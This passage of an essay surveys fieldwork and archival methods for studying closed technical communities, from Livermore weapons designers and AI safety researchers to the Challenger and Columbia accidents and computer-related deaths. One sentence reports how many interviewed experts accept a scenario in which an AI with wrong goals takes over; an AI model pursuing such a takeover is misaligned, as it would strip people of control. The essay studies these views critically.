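Forsythe had years of access to the builders of expert systems, but the companies that build today's most capable models have trade secrets to protect and little need for an anthropologist. Hugh Gusterson faced even tighter limits on access in the 1980s, when he decided to study nuclear weapons designers.

### A laboratory closed to visitors

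Gusterson had campaigned against nuclear weapons in San Francisco. He debated a weapons designer at a high school, found that he liked him, and began to wonder what kind of people did this work. In 1987 he moved to Livermore, California, whose laboratory had designed the neutron bomb, according to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* (1996). His book about the laboratory's scientists, *Nuclear Rites*, came out in 1996.

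*How to Study People Who Do Not Want to be Studied* (Souleles, 2018) quotes Gusterson's complaint that the Livermore laboratory had 8,000 employees and that national security laws forbade him to observe them at work. The father of a student in his department designed weapons there, and Gusterson drove to Livermore one evening to ask him whether a study was feasible. The man told him his life story for three hours, as Dreifus reports in *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists* (2002). After that, Gusterson asked each person he interviewed to suggest others. He lived with laboratory employees, went to the town's churches, bars and singles group, and ate lunch in the laboratory's cafeteria. He called this "deep hanging out", and he always told people who he was and what he was doing.

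Gusterson kept up his fieldwork for two and a half years, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997). But because of secrecy, his book *Nuclear Rites* rests on interviews rather than participant observation, as Yee (1998) notes in a review. Gusterson could learn how designers talked about bombs but could not watch them design one. Finding interviewees through a chain of introductions also tends to miss people whom nobody recommends.

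He also studied the secrecy itself. Staff could not discuss their work at home, and one woman learned what her husband was working on only when she sat in on his interview. Employees also policed themselves, for example by staying away from peace activists' meetings.

### How designers came to trust the bomb

Many of the scientists were Christians deeply convinced that their work was moral, according to the book's publisher, the University of California Press. An unexpected number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. One former protester had left graduate school when physics jobs were scarce. He reasoned that conventional weapons actually kill people, while nuclear weapons save lives by deterring war.

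In an extract published by the Los Alamos Study Group, Gusterson quotes a former administrator who had joined the antinuclear movement. The man's impression was that most employees took the job because they needed work and had thought little about whether it was moral. Gusterson himself described the laboratory as actively shaping what new scientists feared, enjoyed and believed, so that all of it served deterrence.

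Nuclear tests were central to this. A leading designer spent 18 months preparing for a single explosion. If the bomb went off with the force he had predicted, he knew he had understood the physics. Gusterson thought each success also persuaded designers that people could control the weapons, and that this confidence carried over to deterrence. The designers' technical language helped, because it described human bodies as components that interact with blast waves and broken glass. But the training did not work on everyone. Of three scientists who had watched explosions above ground, one called the result spectacular and another had lasting misgivings. The third had crouched in terror and wet himself, and eventually gave up such work.

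The step from tests to deterrence is the most speculative part of the account. Gusterson told Dreifus that it happened "at a deep unconscious level", which an interview can hardly confirm, and he added that scientists also just like doing experiments. The end of US testing in 1992 offered a partial check, since designers who had never seen a test should have had less of this confidence. Gusterson reported that the younger ones were wistful about having missed the tests, but this doesn't show whether they trusted the weapons any less. In *A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns* (Gusterson 2005), he drew on more than 15 years of research to argue that designers' training had become longer and more formal as the laboratories matured and testing ended.

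Livermore changed Gusterson too. He stopped having bad dreams about nuclear war, which he took as a sign that he had done the fieldwork properly. The same change would also be expected if the laboratory's culture had influenced him as it influenced its recruits. MIT Technology Review's reviewer, who opposed the weapons, praised his empathy but complained that he had confused respecting people's stories with giving up moral judgement. MIT News reported that he now considered the work "important and honorable", but in the sentence it quotes from his book, those words describe what the weapons designer believed. As an unusual safeguard for readers, the book ends with fourteen pages of comments by nine of the people he studied, including laboratory workers, church leaders and activists.

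### AI safety as an epistemic community

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton argued in 2024 that AI safety had become an epistemic community, a group of people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. The scientists who advised governments on the ozone layer are a common example of such a group. In the Princeton researchers' account, the AI safety community grew out of overlapping groups interested in existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Many members also drew on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and on longtermism, which gives great weight to people who will live far in the future.

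The study examined four "sites", which Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, lists in its notice of a talk by Ahmed. They are web forums and career advice, which bring people into the community; forecasts of when very capable AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be; research papers on safety, which circulate on the forums; and prize competitions, which reward answers to questions that the organisers choose. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community's recruiting and its research reinforce each other. For example, a student might read on a forum that dangerous AI is probably ten years away, change her career plans, and later write a paper that forecasters cite.

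All four sites produce a great deal of public text, so outsiders can study them without a company's permission, though only through what members choose to publish. Ahmed's talk also covered a second project that could come closer to fieldwork. It is about the working practices of people in AI alignment, the part of the field that tries to make systems act as people intend.

Ahmed and colleagues say that the community is influential because its members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. In 2022 a fund backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for many of its projects, but the community carried on after his company went bankrupt. This is good evidence that the community lasts, but weaker evidence that it changes decisions. To show that it does, a researcher would have to find out who proposed a particular law or company rule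 and whether others would have proposed it anyway. *Contesting AI Safety*, in Tech Policy Press, nevertheless cites the study while stating that this culture drives much of today's research and policymaking.

The study also can't show that the community's beliefs are wrong. Epidemiologists also have career advice, forecasts, journals and prizes, and nobody takes this as a reason to doubt that viruses spread. But the study can show where the community might miss a shared mistake, because the people checking a forecast may have learned the subject from the people who made it.

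### Replies from people in the field

Safety researchers seem to have written little about the study, though they have said much more about whether their field is too closed. When someone shared the study on a forum that many of them use, one reader complained of having trouble finding its main point.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* collects several reasons AI safety researchers work outside universities and journals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Alex Altair, who had been vetting applicants for his research team, found it much easier to take on people he already knew. David Krueger, an AI professor, said safety researchers had told him they didn't publish in the usual places because they were too busy, didn't know how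 to write such papers, and already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

Speed is a good reason to post a result before review, but not a reason to skip review later. Krueger's last reason nearly restates the problem.

Some members agree with the critics. Euan McLean interviewed 17 safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean 2024). When he asked about the field's mistakes, insularity and too little independent thought were among the most common answers. He also found more opposition to standard views than he had expected. Because he had chosen his interviewees partly for their diversity of opinion, some disagreement was bound to appear, which makes it weaker evidence against the picture of a single coherent community.

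*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a forum analysis of the field's funding and publications, found that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. If that is right, the fieldwork describes a period when a few private donors mattered more than they do now.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification of results and a structured record of what remains uncertain. The code has four levels of disclosure, so that some checking is possible even when dangerous or commercial details are kept secret. Navaie also read ten alignment papers to see how common such practices were. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, but none cited an independent test of its central claim, whether a replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break the system.

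Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common. He acknowledges that ten papers coded by one person are a small basis for this. A new paper also can't cite a replication that hasn't happened yet, so it could score zero however carefully others checked it afterwards. A better test would be to search for later attempts to check papers that are several years old, and to do the same for ordinary machine-learning papers.

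### An intern in an AI laboratory

For *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (2024), Yung-Hsuan Wu watched a technical team at work, which Gusterson could not do. The team belonged to a Swiss-Maltese foundation that helps small and developing states with diplomacy. From October to December 2023, Wu joined its meetings online, visited its AI laboratory in Belgrade twice, looked at code, and interviewed staff. He calls this an "AI lab study", a term he takes from Florian Jaton, because the researcher watches people make a model instead of examining the finished product.

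The team was building a system to turn recordings of international conferences into written reports, so they had to decide what a report is. The foundation's director wanted a fixed sequence of steps that software could carry out, which left out what a human reporter might do on impulse, such as emailing a speaker to ask what she meant. A linguist taught the team to see a conference session as questions and answers, and a debater taught them to split each answer into key points and supporting facts. The foundation's lead reporter, who had covered these events for years, wanted to know only what was new, but a diplomat at her first conference might need the parts the reporter wanted to skip.

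The laboratory's manager worried about a chatbot that used the transcripts to answer questions. If it found a sentence in which Donald Trump called for a border wall, it could not tell whether he was president at the time, so it might present a private opinion as American policy. The foundation gave users a button that showed the passages behind an answer. The manager called his worry a performance problem, but Wu argues that it was an ethical one because the chatbot could mislead users about a country's position. Wu also claims that every design decision about an AI model is both technical and ethical.

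The examples support a narrower claim, that people made choices about whose needs counted, often without describing them as such. If every decision is an ethical one, the word "ethical" no longer helps observers pick out the decisions that need attention, which they have to do.

Wu proposes an "ethnographic audit trail" as a remedy. An ordinary audit trail is a log of the steps people took in developing a system, such as the record of code changes that programmers' software already keeps. For the chatbot, this log might show that the method of finding passages changed on a certain day. An ethnographer working alongside the team would keep a second, chronological record of why the team changed it, which alternatives they considered, and who had the final say. Auditors could later compare this record with the company's stated principles, and it might reveal risks that those principles do not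 mention.

Nobody had tested the idea when Wu proposed it, and he admits that it would be expensive and hard to scale. The ethnographer would also need enough technical experience to know which of thousands of small changes to record. Companies may have a stronger objection, because a court could demand a dated record of the options they rejected.

Wu discloses that he was a paid intern at the foundation, though he did the study separately for his master's thesis, and that he wrote part of what he was studying. This was a script for instructing a model how to summarise panel discussions, and he based it on the handful of conferences he had attended. The foundation was a smaller and friendlier setting than a company competing with rivals, but even there he could not publish the technical material he had seen.

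### Unfinished fieldwork in the Bay Area

Spencer Kaplan, a doctoral candidate in anthropology at Yale, has been studying AI researchers and developers around San Francisco. In April 2024 the Wenner-Gren Foundation approved a grant for his fieldwork. In *Encoding the Future*, Kaplan (2024) planned to combine participant observation, interviews and media analysis, at official industry sites and in the places where researchers spend their free time. He wanted to trace how two visions of the future, one in which humanity flourishes because of AI and another in which AI destroys civilisation, affected people's work and lives.

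A later profile by NYU's Institute for Public Knowledge describes a somewhat different focus. In his dissertation, Kaplan examines how people who build some of the most capable AI systems study and use them with techniques from the human sciences and from the management of workers. These builders often say that nobody can fully understand or control the systems. Fieldwork often changes a project's focus, because the researcher learns what the people being studied spend their time on.

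This AI fieldwork is for a dissertation in progress, and he does not appear to have published findings from it as of October 2026. The publications in his profile cover subjects such as blockchain and finance. Marketplace, an American radio programme, interviewed him about AI workers after the Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon publicly quit over the dangers of AI.

If the profile is right, one of Gusterson's explanations may not apply to AI. At Livermore, designers learned from successful tests that they were in control. Kaplan's researchers also test their systems constantly, yet many say they are not in control.

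### Interviews and reporting

McLean's interviews and the journalist Jasmine Sun's reporting cover some of the same people, and neither is ethnography in the usual sense. McLean wanted to collect ideas that he thought existed only in people's heads and in "lunchtime conversations at AI labs and coworking spaces". An ethnographer would have tried to attend such lunches, as Gusterson did. McLean instead interviewed people between March 2023 and February 2024, asking each a similar list of questions, including how AI might cause a catastrophe and what the field should do about it.

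The common questions make the answers easier to compare than most fieldnotes. Seven people at least partly accepted the story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly disagreed with it. Not everyone discussed every topic, so the other eight can't be counted on either side. Everyone McLean approached took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organisations, was available, though several interviewees criticised it. McLean asks readers to take the results "appropriately lightly".

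Sun lives in San Francisco, goes to the AI community's parties, and calls her work an "anthropology of disruption". In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on working in AI safety, she described hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers from the leading companies, some of them friends and others strangers. She asked what advice they would give a 17-year-old with average grades. Almost all said they had no idea, because they expected AI to take so many jobs.

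She then asked why they were building it. Some thought curing diseases and ending poverty would be worth the disruption. Others said a rival would build the technology if they didn't, so they might as well try to make it safer and earn a share of the profits. Livermore's designers made a similar argument about deterrence. In both cases, people can see working on a dangerous technology as the responsible choice. But the Livermore scientists were at ease with the bomb, while Sun says it is not unusual for AI researchers to put the chance of AI killing everyone at around 10 per cent.

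Her interviewer wondered whether some of the bleaker remarks were posturing. Sun agreed that people often exaggerate, but said the jokes still affect where they choose to work. A friend at Berkeley had told her that about half the doctoral students in her year had decided to graduate early to get jobs at AI companies, a claim that could be checked against university records.

Sun has spent longer around these people than many fieldworkers do. Her account differs from an ethnography mainly in that readers can check less of it. Like Sun, ethnographers hide names, but they normally report how many people they spoke to, how they found them and how they analysed their notes. Without those details, Sun's readers have to trust her sense of which views are common.

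### Access, money and sympathy

Powerful people often refuse to let researchers study them. Souleles asked 100 private equity firms, which buy and sell whole companies, if he could observe them. Two showed some interest but then stopped replying, and none let him in. He then went to industry conferences, where people in this closed field present themselves to the public, and eventually interviewed 83 people in finance. The same approach could work for AI, although people at a conference usually know they are representing their employer.

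Wu gained access because he could write some code. The more a visitor can help with difficult tasks, the more the team trusts them and lets them see, which Wu calls a "skill-to-access" ratio. This favours people who already think like the team. Kaplan worked at an AI start-up before graduate school, which probably helps him in the same way.

Access can also compromise the researcher. In *Consuming Anthropology*, Suchman, who had been an anthropologist at Xerox, compares this position to that of a war reporter who travels with soldiers. The reporter sees things that nobody else can, but may lose the distance needed to report them. In *Complicit Positioning*, Sedgwick describes similar problems for ethnographers employed by the companies they study. An embedded safety evaluator would face them too.

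Secrecy makes it harder for researchers to publish what they find. A former OpenAI employee, who asked not to be named because he feared retaliation, told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked research papers for anything unflattering. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start. Anyone who studies AI safety through published papers, as Ahmed and colleagues partly did, may therefore be reading only what a company's lawyers allowed. Current employees could describe the projects missing from those papers, but confidentiality agreements may forbid it. Even if an anthropologist promised to hide their names, colleagues in a team of six could probably work out who had spoken.

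Many of these observers have financial ties to the people they describe. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, a large donor to AI safety, and discloses this in the article. This funding makes its criticism of the field more believable, for the same reason that Google's researchers were believable about the problems in Thai clinics. McLean's report appeared on the website of FAR.AI, a safety organisation whose founder was one of his interviewees and commented on drafts. Kaplan's funders are a government agency, a foundation and a scholarly society.

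Researchers also arrive with opinions. Kaplan's grant summary called generative AI "already impactful—and harmful" before the fieldwork had produced any results. Ahmed had worked at the AI Now Institute, a prominent critic of the AI industry. Gusterson began as an opponent of the bomb, yet his critics later complained that he was too kind to his subjects, which suggests that such opinions need not ruin a study. A hostile researcher may get fewer honest answers, while a friendly one may stop asking awkward questions. Printing the subjects' replies, as Gusterson did, at least lets readers see what the subjects dispute.

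### "Cult" and "religion"

Some people describe the AI world as a cult or a religion. One article that Marketplace listed with its Kaplan interview, from Tech Policy Press, has "the Cult of AI" in its title. The computer scientist Naomi Saphra told Transformer that academics used to view AI alignment with the suspicion "you have about someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". She was describing how her colleagues felt, not claiming that they were right.

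Those who use the labels can point to real features of the safety community. Many of its prominent researchers say the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky drew them into the field, partly through his Harry Potter fan fiction. Some live, date and socialise online almost exclusively with one another. Many expect AI to transform or end the world within their lifetimes and choose their careers accordingly.

Members can reply that most of this is true of any small field in an expensive city. Academics, for example, often marry each other and then have trouble finding two jobs in one place. The community also tolerates a good deal of criticism. Krueger used its own forum to tell members that some academics saw them as very confident but poorly informed. And interest in the subject has spread well beyond the original group. Applications to MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, rose about twentyfold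 in three years.

Labels like these also have political uses. Sun told 80,000 Hours that opponents of AI regulation use "doomer" as an insult, and that the label discourages young people from working on safety. "Cult" could have the same effect, because it gives listeners a reason to ignore an argument.

Anthropologists often use religious terms without meaning them as an insult. When Gusterson called nuclear tests rites of passage, he did not mean that the physics was false, but the people he studied could still find the term patronising. When he presented his research, one bomb designer turned up in a loincloth and shook a goat's head with a rattle inside it each time Gusterson made a point. *Aligning the Self* (2026), a paper for a conference in November, is more careful and does not call AI a religion. It draws on fieldwork with Iranian AI scientists who moved to Silicon Valley, and describes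 how they use the vocabulary of AI to deal with what remains of an authoritarian religious past.

Calling a group a cult usually implies that members lose a lot by leaving. A fieldworker could investigate this by following people who stop believing that AI is an existential threat and finding out whether they keep their friends, housing and grants.

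## Reconstructing accidents from archives

Some failures are too rare for a fieldworker to witness. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent about nine years studying one, the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, mostly through documents. She called her method historical ethnography, which means reconstructing an organisation's everyday working culture from its archive.

### The Challenger launch

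Challenger's solid-fuel boosters came in segments, and rubber-like O-rings sealed the joints to keep hot gas in. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025), in the hours before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. At liftoff it was 36°F (2°C). The O-rings failed, Challenger broke up after 73 seconds, and all seven people on board died.

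The presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that O-rings had been coming back damaged for years. It also concluded that NASA's managers had broken safety rules and had not told their superiors about the engineers' objections. Vaughan, who had studied corporate crime, was looking for a case of misconduct in an organisation not run for profit. Challenger seemed to fit her theory that competition and scarcity push organisations to break rules, that their structure makes this easy, and that regulators fail to stop them.

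*Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan 2004) describes how Vaughan found out that it didn't. The commission had demanded every NASA document about the boosters and later deposited its evidence at the National Archives. Vaughan had more than 122,000 pages of these documents, about 2,500 pages of public testimony, and some 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 per cent of the interviewees never testified in public. She also used freedom-of-information law to get the engineers' risk assessments for every shuttle launch. Few researchers see this much of an organisation's internal paperwork, and she could because an inquiry with legal powers had collected it.

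To decide whether this was misconduct, Vaughan picked the three most controversial of the alleged violations and looked up the rules. She told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that it took her until the thirteenth month of the project to realise that the managers had followed NASA's rules in all three cases. She threw out her hypothesis and started again.

The commission had misunderstood NASA's vocabulary. In 1985, after serious O-ring damage, NASA put a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and a manager then waived it before each of that year's remaining flights. Commission members were furious because they took "waive" to mean "ignore". But at NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed document allowing an exception after that review, so the manager thought he was telling them that he had followed the rules.

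The commission also reported that a NASA technician, Leon Ray, had called the booster design "unacceptable" in 1977. Vaughan found Ray's memo, which said that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable and listed several changes that would fix it. Ray later joined the team that made them.

### How damage came to seem normal

Vaughan then went through every decision about the boosters from 1977 to 1985 and kept finding the same sequence. Engineers found unexpected damage to an O-ring after a flight and treated it as a possible danger. They analysed it, sometimes made a fix, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. After the shuttle flew again and returned safely, the standard they had used to accept the damage became a precedent, so they saw the next damaged O-ring as a variation on something they had already approved. Over several years they accepted more and more erosion. Vaughan called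 this the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation comes to accept repeated warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong.

The warnings were easy to discount one at a time. One flight might have damage, followed by a repair and several flights without damage. Some damage seemed to have causes that were unlikely to recur. Once damage became frequent, it seemed routine.

NASA was also short of money and had promised frequent launches. Vaughan argues that managers and engineers had learned in their training to expect compromises between safety, cost and schedule. One manager told her that he spent far more time on the parachutes than on the joints, because a booster whose parachutes failed would sink and be expensive to replace. On the joints, he said, "we were just eroding O-rings".

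NASA had several safety bodies and a four-level review before each launch, but less information reached each higher level. At the lowest level, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. At the top level, the boosters got two pages and ten minutes. Outside inspectors visited infrequently and relied on NASA's engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

The commission that investigated the Challenger accident had described safety-minded engineers whom managers ignored for years. Vaughan found that the engineers who opposed the launch had themselves accepted the earlier damage in charts they produced. In her account, the cold on the night before the launch was one more anomaly, and the objectors lacked the data that NASA's procedures required to stop a launch.

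An organisation that correctly learns to ignore a harmless warning goes through the same steps. The breast radiologists who learned to dismiss their software's marks may have been right to do so. So those steps alone don't identify normalization of deviance. Identifying it also requires judging how good the evidence was each time people decided that a risk was acceptable. At NASA, much of that evidence was that the last shuttle had come back.

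### Objections to Vaughan's account

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, had compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan replies that the engineers were not simply relying on luck, because they analysed the damage every time. But she also says that successful flights helped to convince them, and Feynman's comparison holds up on that point. Someone who spins the cylinder of a six-shot revolver before each turn has a 40 per cent chance of surviving five turns, and surviving them does not make the sixth any safer. Both could be right, because Feynman was criticising the reasoning and Vaughan was explaining why people believed it.

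Before publication, Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed at NASA and its contractor. Most had only small factual corrections. The exception was Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had opposed the launch most vigorously, who told her, "You make us sound like puppets." The others' acceptance is weak support for her interpretation, since people accused of misconduct would prefer an account in which they made a mistake.

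Vaughan reports this complaint without answering it directly. To those who blame individuals, she generally replies that NASA made the same kind of decision even as its staff changed, so replacing managers would not have prevented another accident. That is a good argument about prevention, but Boisjoly was asking whether people could have acted differently that night. He and six other engineers did object, so the danger had evidently not become normal for everyone.

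Others blamed a macho, "can-do" culture. Vaughan answers that such a culture would not have tolerated so many delays. Challenger's launch had already slipped three times, and the engineers who objected to launching had earlier caused a two-month delay. She concedes that she could have tested the idea better by interviewing women in non-technical jobs at NASA, because hardly any women appeared in the records.

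Vaughan ended her 1996 book by warning that economy and production were again priorities at NASA. In 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, during launch, and the shuttle broke apart on its return. Foam had been coming loose for years, and Vaughan recounts that a few days after the accident, the programme's manager held up a piece and said, "We were comfortable with it."

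The official report on Columbia echoed Vaughan's findings about Challenger, but it was not independent confirmation. The investigators had taken her on as a consultant and researcher, and she says in *NASA Revisited* that she wrote one of the report's chapters.

### Testing two explanations against the records

The Challenger accident is a good case for trying out process tracing, which compares the records we would expect to find under rival explanations. One explanation is that managers knew the O-rings were dangerous and launched anyway to keep to the schedule. The other is that managers and engineers had both come to believe that damage to the O-rings was acceptable.

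A record helps us choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. The archive contains plenty of evidence of schedule pressure, but we would expect that under either explanation.

The table uses three records that can. It starts from an 80 per cent probability of a knowing gamble, to represent someone who has just read the commission's report. All the percentages are illustrative guesses.

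| Record | Chance of finding it after a knowing gamble | Chance of finding it if the danger seemed normal | Updated probability of a knowing gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed waivers that follow NASA's procedure | 30% | 90% | 57% |
| Charts accepting the damage, made by engineers who later opposed the launch | 20% | 80% | 25% |
| Managers' silence to their superiors about the engineers' objections | 80% | 40% | 40% |

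Of 100 cases like this one, 80 would be knowing gambles, and 30 per cent of those, or 24, would leave proper waivers. Of the other 20, 90 per cent, or 18, would leave them. So 42 cases would have proper waivers, and 24 of those would be knowing gambles, which gives the first result of 57 per cent. Each later row starts from the result of the row above.

The engineers' charts change the estimate most, because engineers who thought managers were gambling with the O-rings would be unlikely to have signed off on the damage. The managers' silence shifts it in the opposite direction. Vaughan thinks this silence resulted from how information moved through NASA, rather than from individuals hiding things. Anyone who agrees would put the same figure in both columns of the last row, which leaves the probability at 25 per cent. The table therefore also shows where two readers of the same archive disagree.

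Multiplying through the rows assumes that the records are independent, but they may not be, since an agency that documents everything will produce both waivers and charts. Counting the two as separate evidence then exaggerates the case against a gamble.

A memo in which a manager wrote that he expected an O-ring to fail but could not accept another delay would almost settle whether managers knowingly gambled. Researchers call such evidence a smoking gun. Not finding it is much weaker evidence against the explanation, because people who knowingly gamble seldom write it down. A hoop test can rule an explanation out, but passing one doesn't prove the explanation. Vaughan's first hypothesis, that managers had broken the rules, failed a hoop test when she looked the rules up. The broader explanation in the table survived, because people can gamble while following every rule.

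### Hindsight bias

People who know how a story ended tend to think the ending was easier to predict than it was. This hindsight bias also affects which records they look at. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference on the night before the Challenger launch. The commission that investigated the accident called the seven who had opposed launching and none of those who had supported it. It had only three months, and its members searched the documents by keyword, so they read memos apart from what came before and after.

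They also looked at the risk charts for the boosters but not at those for other parts of the shuttle. Feynman was astonished to find the phrase "acceptable risk" on the boosters' charts. Vaughan found the same phrase on charts for other parts, along with a document from before the first flight that explained it. The shuttle was experimental, so some risk would always remain, and engineers had to decide for each part whether that risk was acceptable.

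In 1985 Boisjoly wrote a memo warning of a "catastrophe" if nobody fixed the O-rings. After the accident this looked like a prophecy. Vaughan points out that "catastrophe" was one of NASA's official categories for the effects of a failure, and that more than 700 parts were in the same category as the boosters. She says the word was routine to his colleagues. She may be overcorrecting, because an official term can still be a sincere warning, and Boisjoly went on to fight the launch.

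Vaughan guarded against hindsight mainly by studying the decisions in the order they were made, including those before flights that went well. She also compared what people said later with what they had signed at the time. She put off interviewing the five most important NASA managers until 1992, because she expected memories of such a public event to be "distorted by retrospection".

A stricter protection against hindsight would be to hide the outcome from the people judging the records. A researcher could give engineers from another field the files on 20 shuttle parts as they stood in December 1985, including the O-rings, and ask which parts worried them most. If the engineers did not pick the O-rings, it would be harder to argue that NASA should have known.

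Working forward is also risky, because a researcher who spends years learning to think like the people in the records may come to find everything they did reasonable. Some readers thought this had happened to Gusterson when he studied the weapons designers.

### Near-accidents with nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used historical records to test two general theories of accidents. The first is the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex, so that their parts affect each other in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled, so that a fault spreads before anyone can stop it. *High reliability organizations* (2019) notes that he explained the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident mainly in these terms. It adds that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson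 studies the same features but is more confident that better design and organisation can help.

The second theory grew out of research on organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents. The theory is that an organisation can be highly reliable if it has backup systems, employs disciplined staff and learns from its mistakes.

The American nuclear forces should have been a favourable case for this second theory, since few organisations have had more money, more discipline or a stronger reason to be careful. The high-reliability theory predicts that records of near-accidents will show backups catching faults and commanders learning from them. Perrow's theory predicts that backups will sometimes fail along with what they protect or cause new trouble, and that people will learn little afterwards.

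Sagan examined weapons safety and warning systems during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and used the 1968 crash of an American bomber near Thule, Greenland, to test the idea that backups make a system more reliable. He also uncovered near-accidents that had not been made public. In *Limits of safety*, he reports that adding safety devices to a complex organisation often produced hidden common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several protections at once, as when two fire alarms share an electrical circuit. People's narrower interests also limited what the organisations learned from accidents and near-accidents, and sometimes led to cover-ups.

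Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory did better. Perrow, who was hardly neutral, called Sagan's book extraordinary.

The test is strongest on learning, because the theories make clearly different predictions about what people do after a scare, and an archive can show what they did. It is weaker on how dangerous the weapons were. In every near-accident, somebody or something prevented the accident, so a supporter of high-reliability theory can count it as a success, while a supporter of Perrow's theory can attribute it to luck. Neither theory predicts how many near-accidents to expect.

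The absence of an accidental nuclear war doesn't settle the matter either. If the chance of one was 1 per cent a year, there was still a 61 per cent chance of getting through 50 years without it. If the chance was 0.1 per cent a year, that figure is 95 per cent. Fifty years without an accidental war are therefore only about one and a half times as likely at the lower risk.

The surviving records may also be unrepresentative in either direction. Officers who successfully hid a near-accident left nothing for Sagan to find, which would make the forces look safer than they were. But a crew that corrected a fault in ten seconds may not have written it down, which would make the forces look less reliable than they were.

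### Counting deaths involving computers

In 1994 the sociologist Donald MacKenzie published an attempt to count everyone who had died in computer-related accidents worldwide up to the end of 1992. He explains in *Knowing Machines* that he took his cases from *Software Engineering Notes*, a newsletter in which the computer scientist Peter Neumann had collected readers' reports of computer failures since 1976. Where he could, he then looked for an official inquiry or an independent investigation of each accident. He counted an accident if a computer had been an important cause, even if it had worked exactly as designed.

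He found 1,075 deaths, plus an unknown number, probably in the tens, from one British hospital. He gave the total as 1,100, plus or minus 1,000. A stricter definition could remove most of the cases, and he thought missing cases could add about 1,000 at most. Most of the newsletter's reports came from English-language newspapers, which rarely cover the death of a single factory worker.

| Main cause | Deaths | Share of the 1,075 |
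|---|---|---|
| Human interaction with the computer | 988, plus the "tens" | 92% |
| Physical faults, mostly radio interference | 48 | 4% |
| Software error | 30 | 3% |
| Too little information to say | 9 | 1% |

At the British hospital, staff planning a type of radiotherapy had always corrected the dose by hand for the distance between the machine and the patient's skin. In 1982 the hospital brought in software that made this correction itself, but the staff did not realise this and kept correcting the dose by hand. As a result, about 1,000 cancer patients received too little radiation over nine years. The software calculated correctly and the staff did what they had always done, so testing either alone would have found nothing wrong.

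All 30 deaths from software error came from two cases. Two patients died after a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave them massive overdoses. The other 28 were American soldiers killed in Saudi Arabia in 1991 when their Patriot air-defence system did not fire at an incoming missile. A small error in how the system handled time grew as it ran, and it had been running for more than 100 hours. Restarting it would have cleared the error in 60 to 90 seconds. The army had warned users about "very long run times", but officials assumed that nobody would run the system for long enough to matter. The corrected software arrived the day after the attack. MacKenzie counts this as a software error, but a clearer warning would also have prevented the deaths.

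The 92 per cent figure is therefore much less reliable than it looks. Three airliners account for 816 of the deaths. One crashed in Antarctica in 1979, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, and an American warship, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian one in 1988. Without these three, software error's share rises from 3 to 12 per cent. A single airliner lost to a software fault would have changed the result even more. Software errors also leave no physical trace, so MacKenzie suspected that people under-report them.

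Human interaction was also bound to have a large share because MacKenzie's definition included accidents in which people trusted a working computer too much. Someone who blamed those accidents on human error alone would leave them out. He was more confident of the weaker conclusion that technical failure alone had seldom caused these deaths, which the individual cases support better than the percentages do.

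The count can't show whether computers made anything more dangerous, because MacKenzie had no figures for how much people used them or for how many would have died without them. The *Vincennes* can be compared with a less computerised ship nearby, the *Sides*. The *Vincennes* crew thought the Iranian airliner was descending towards them, although their advanced combat system was correctly tracking it as it climbed. The *Sides* crew recognised that the airliner was no threat. But the *Vincennes* was also in a gun battle with small boats, so the computers may not explain the difference.

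A 2018 summary of the article *Computer-related accidental death* includes MacKenzie's warning that computers can become dangerous when people believe they are safe, and safer when people believe they are dangerous. If he is right, a good safety record can gradually reduce the caution that produced it, much as successful flights did at NASA.

### Did people know beforehand?

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the history of disasters to AI. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model tells two groups apart, such as sick and healthy patients.) They argue that the hazards behind disasters such as the Chernobyl and Fukushima nuclear accidents, the Bhopal chemical leak and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were well known, but that people did not act on them for social, political and economic reasons. They reject the idea that these were freak accidents caused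 by unforeseeable interactions in complex systems.

This puts them at odds with Perrow, who treated unforeseeable interactions as central. Their relation to Vaughan is less simple, because people can know about a hazard without believing it is dangerous. Everyone who worked on the boosters knew that the O-rings were being damaged, but according to Vaughan, most of them did not believe that this made the shuttle unsafe to fly. People who recognise a danger need the power or the incentive to act, but those who think the hazard is harmless must first be convinced otherwise.

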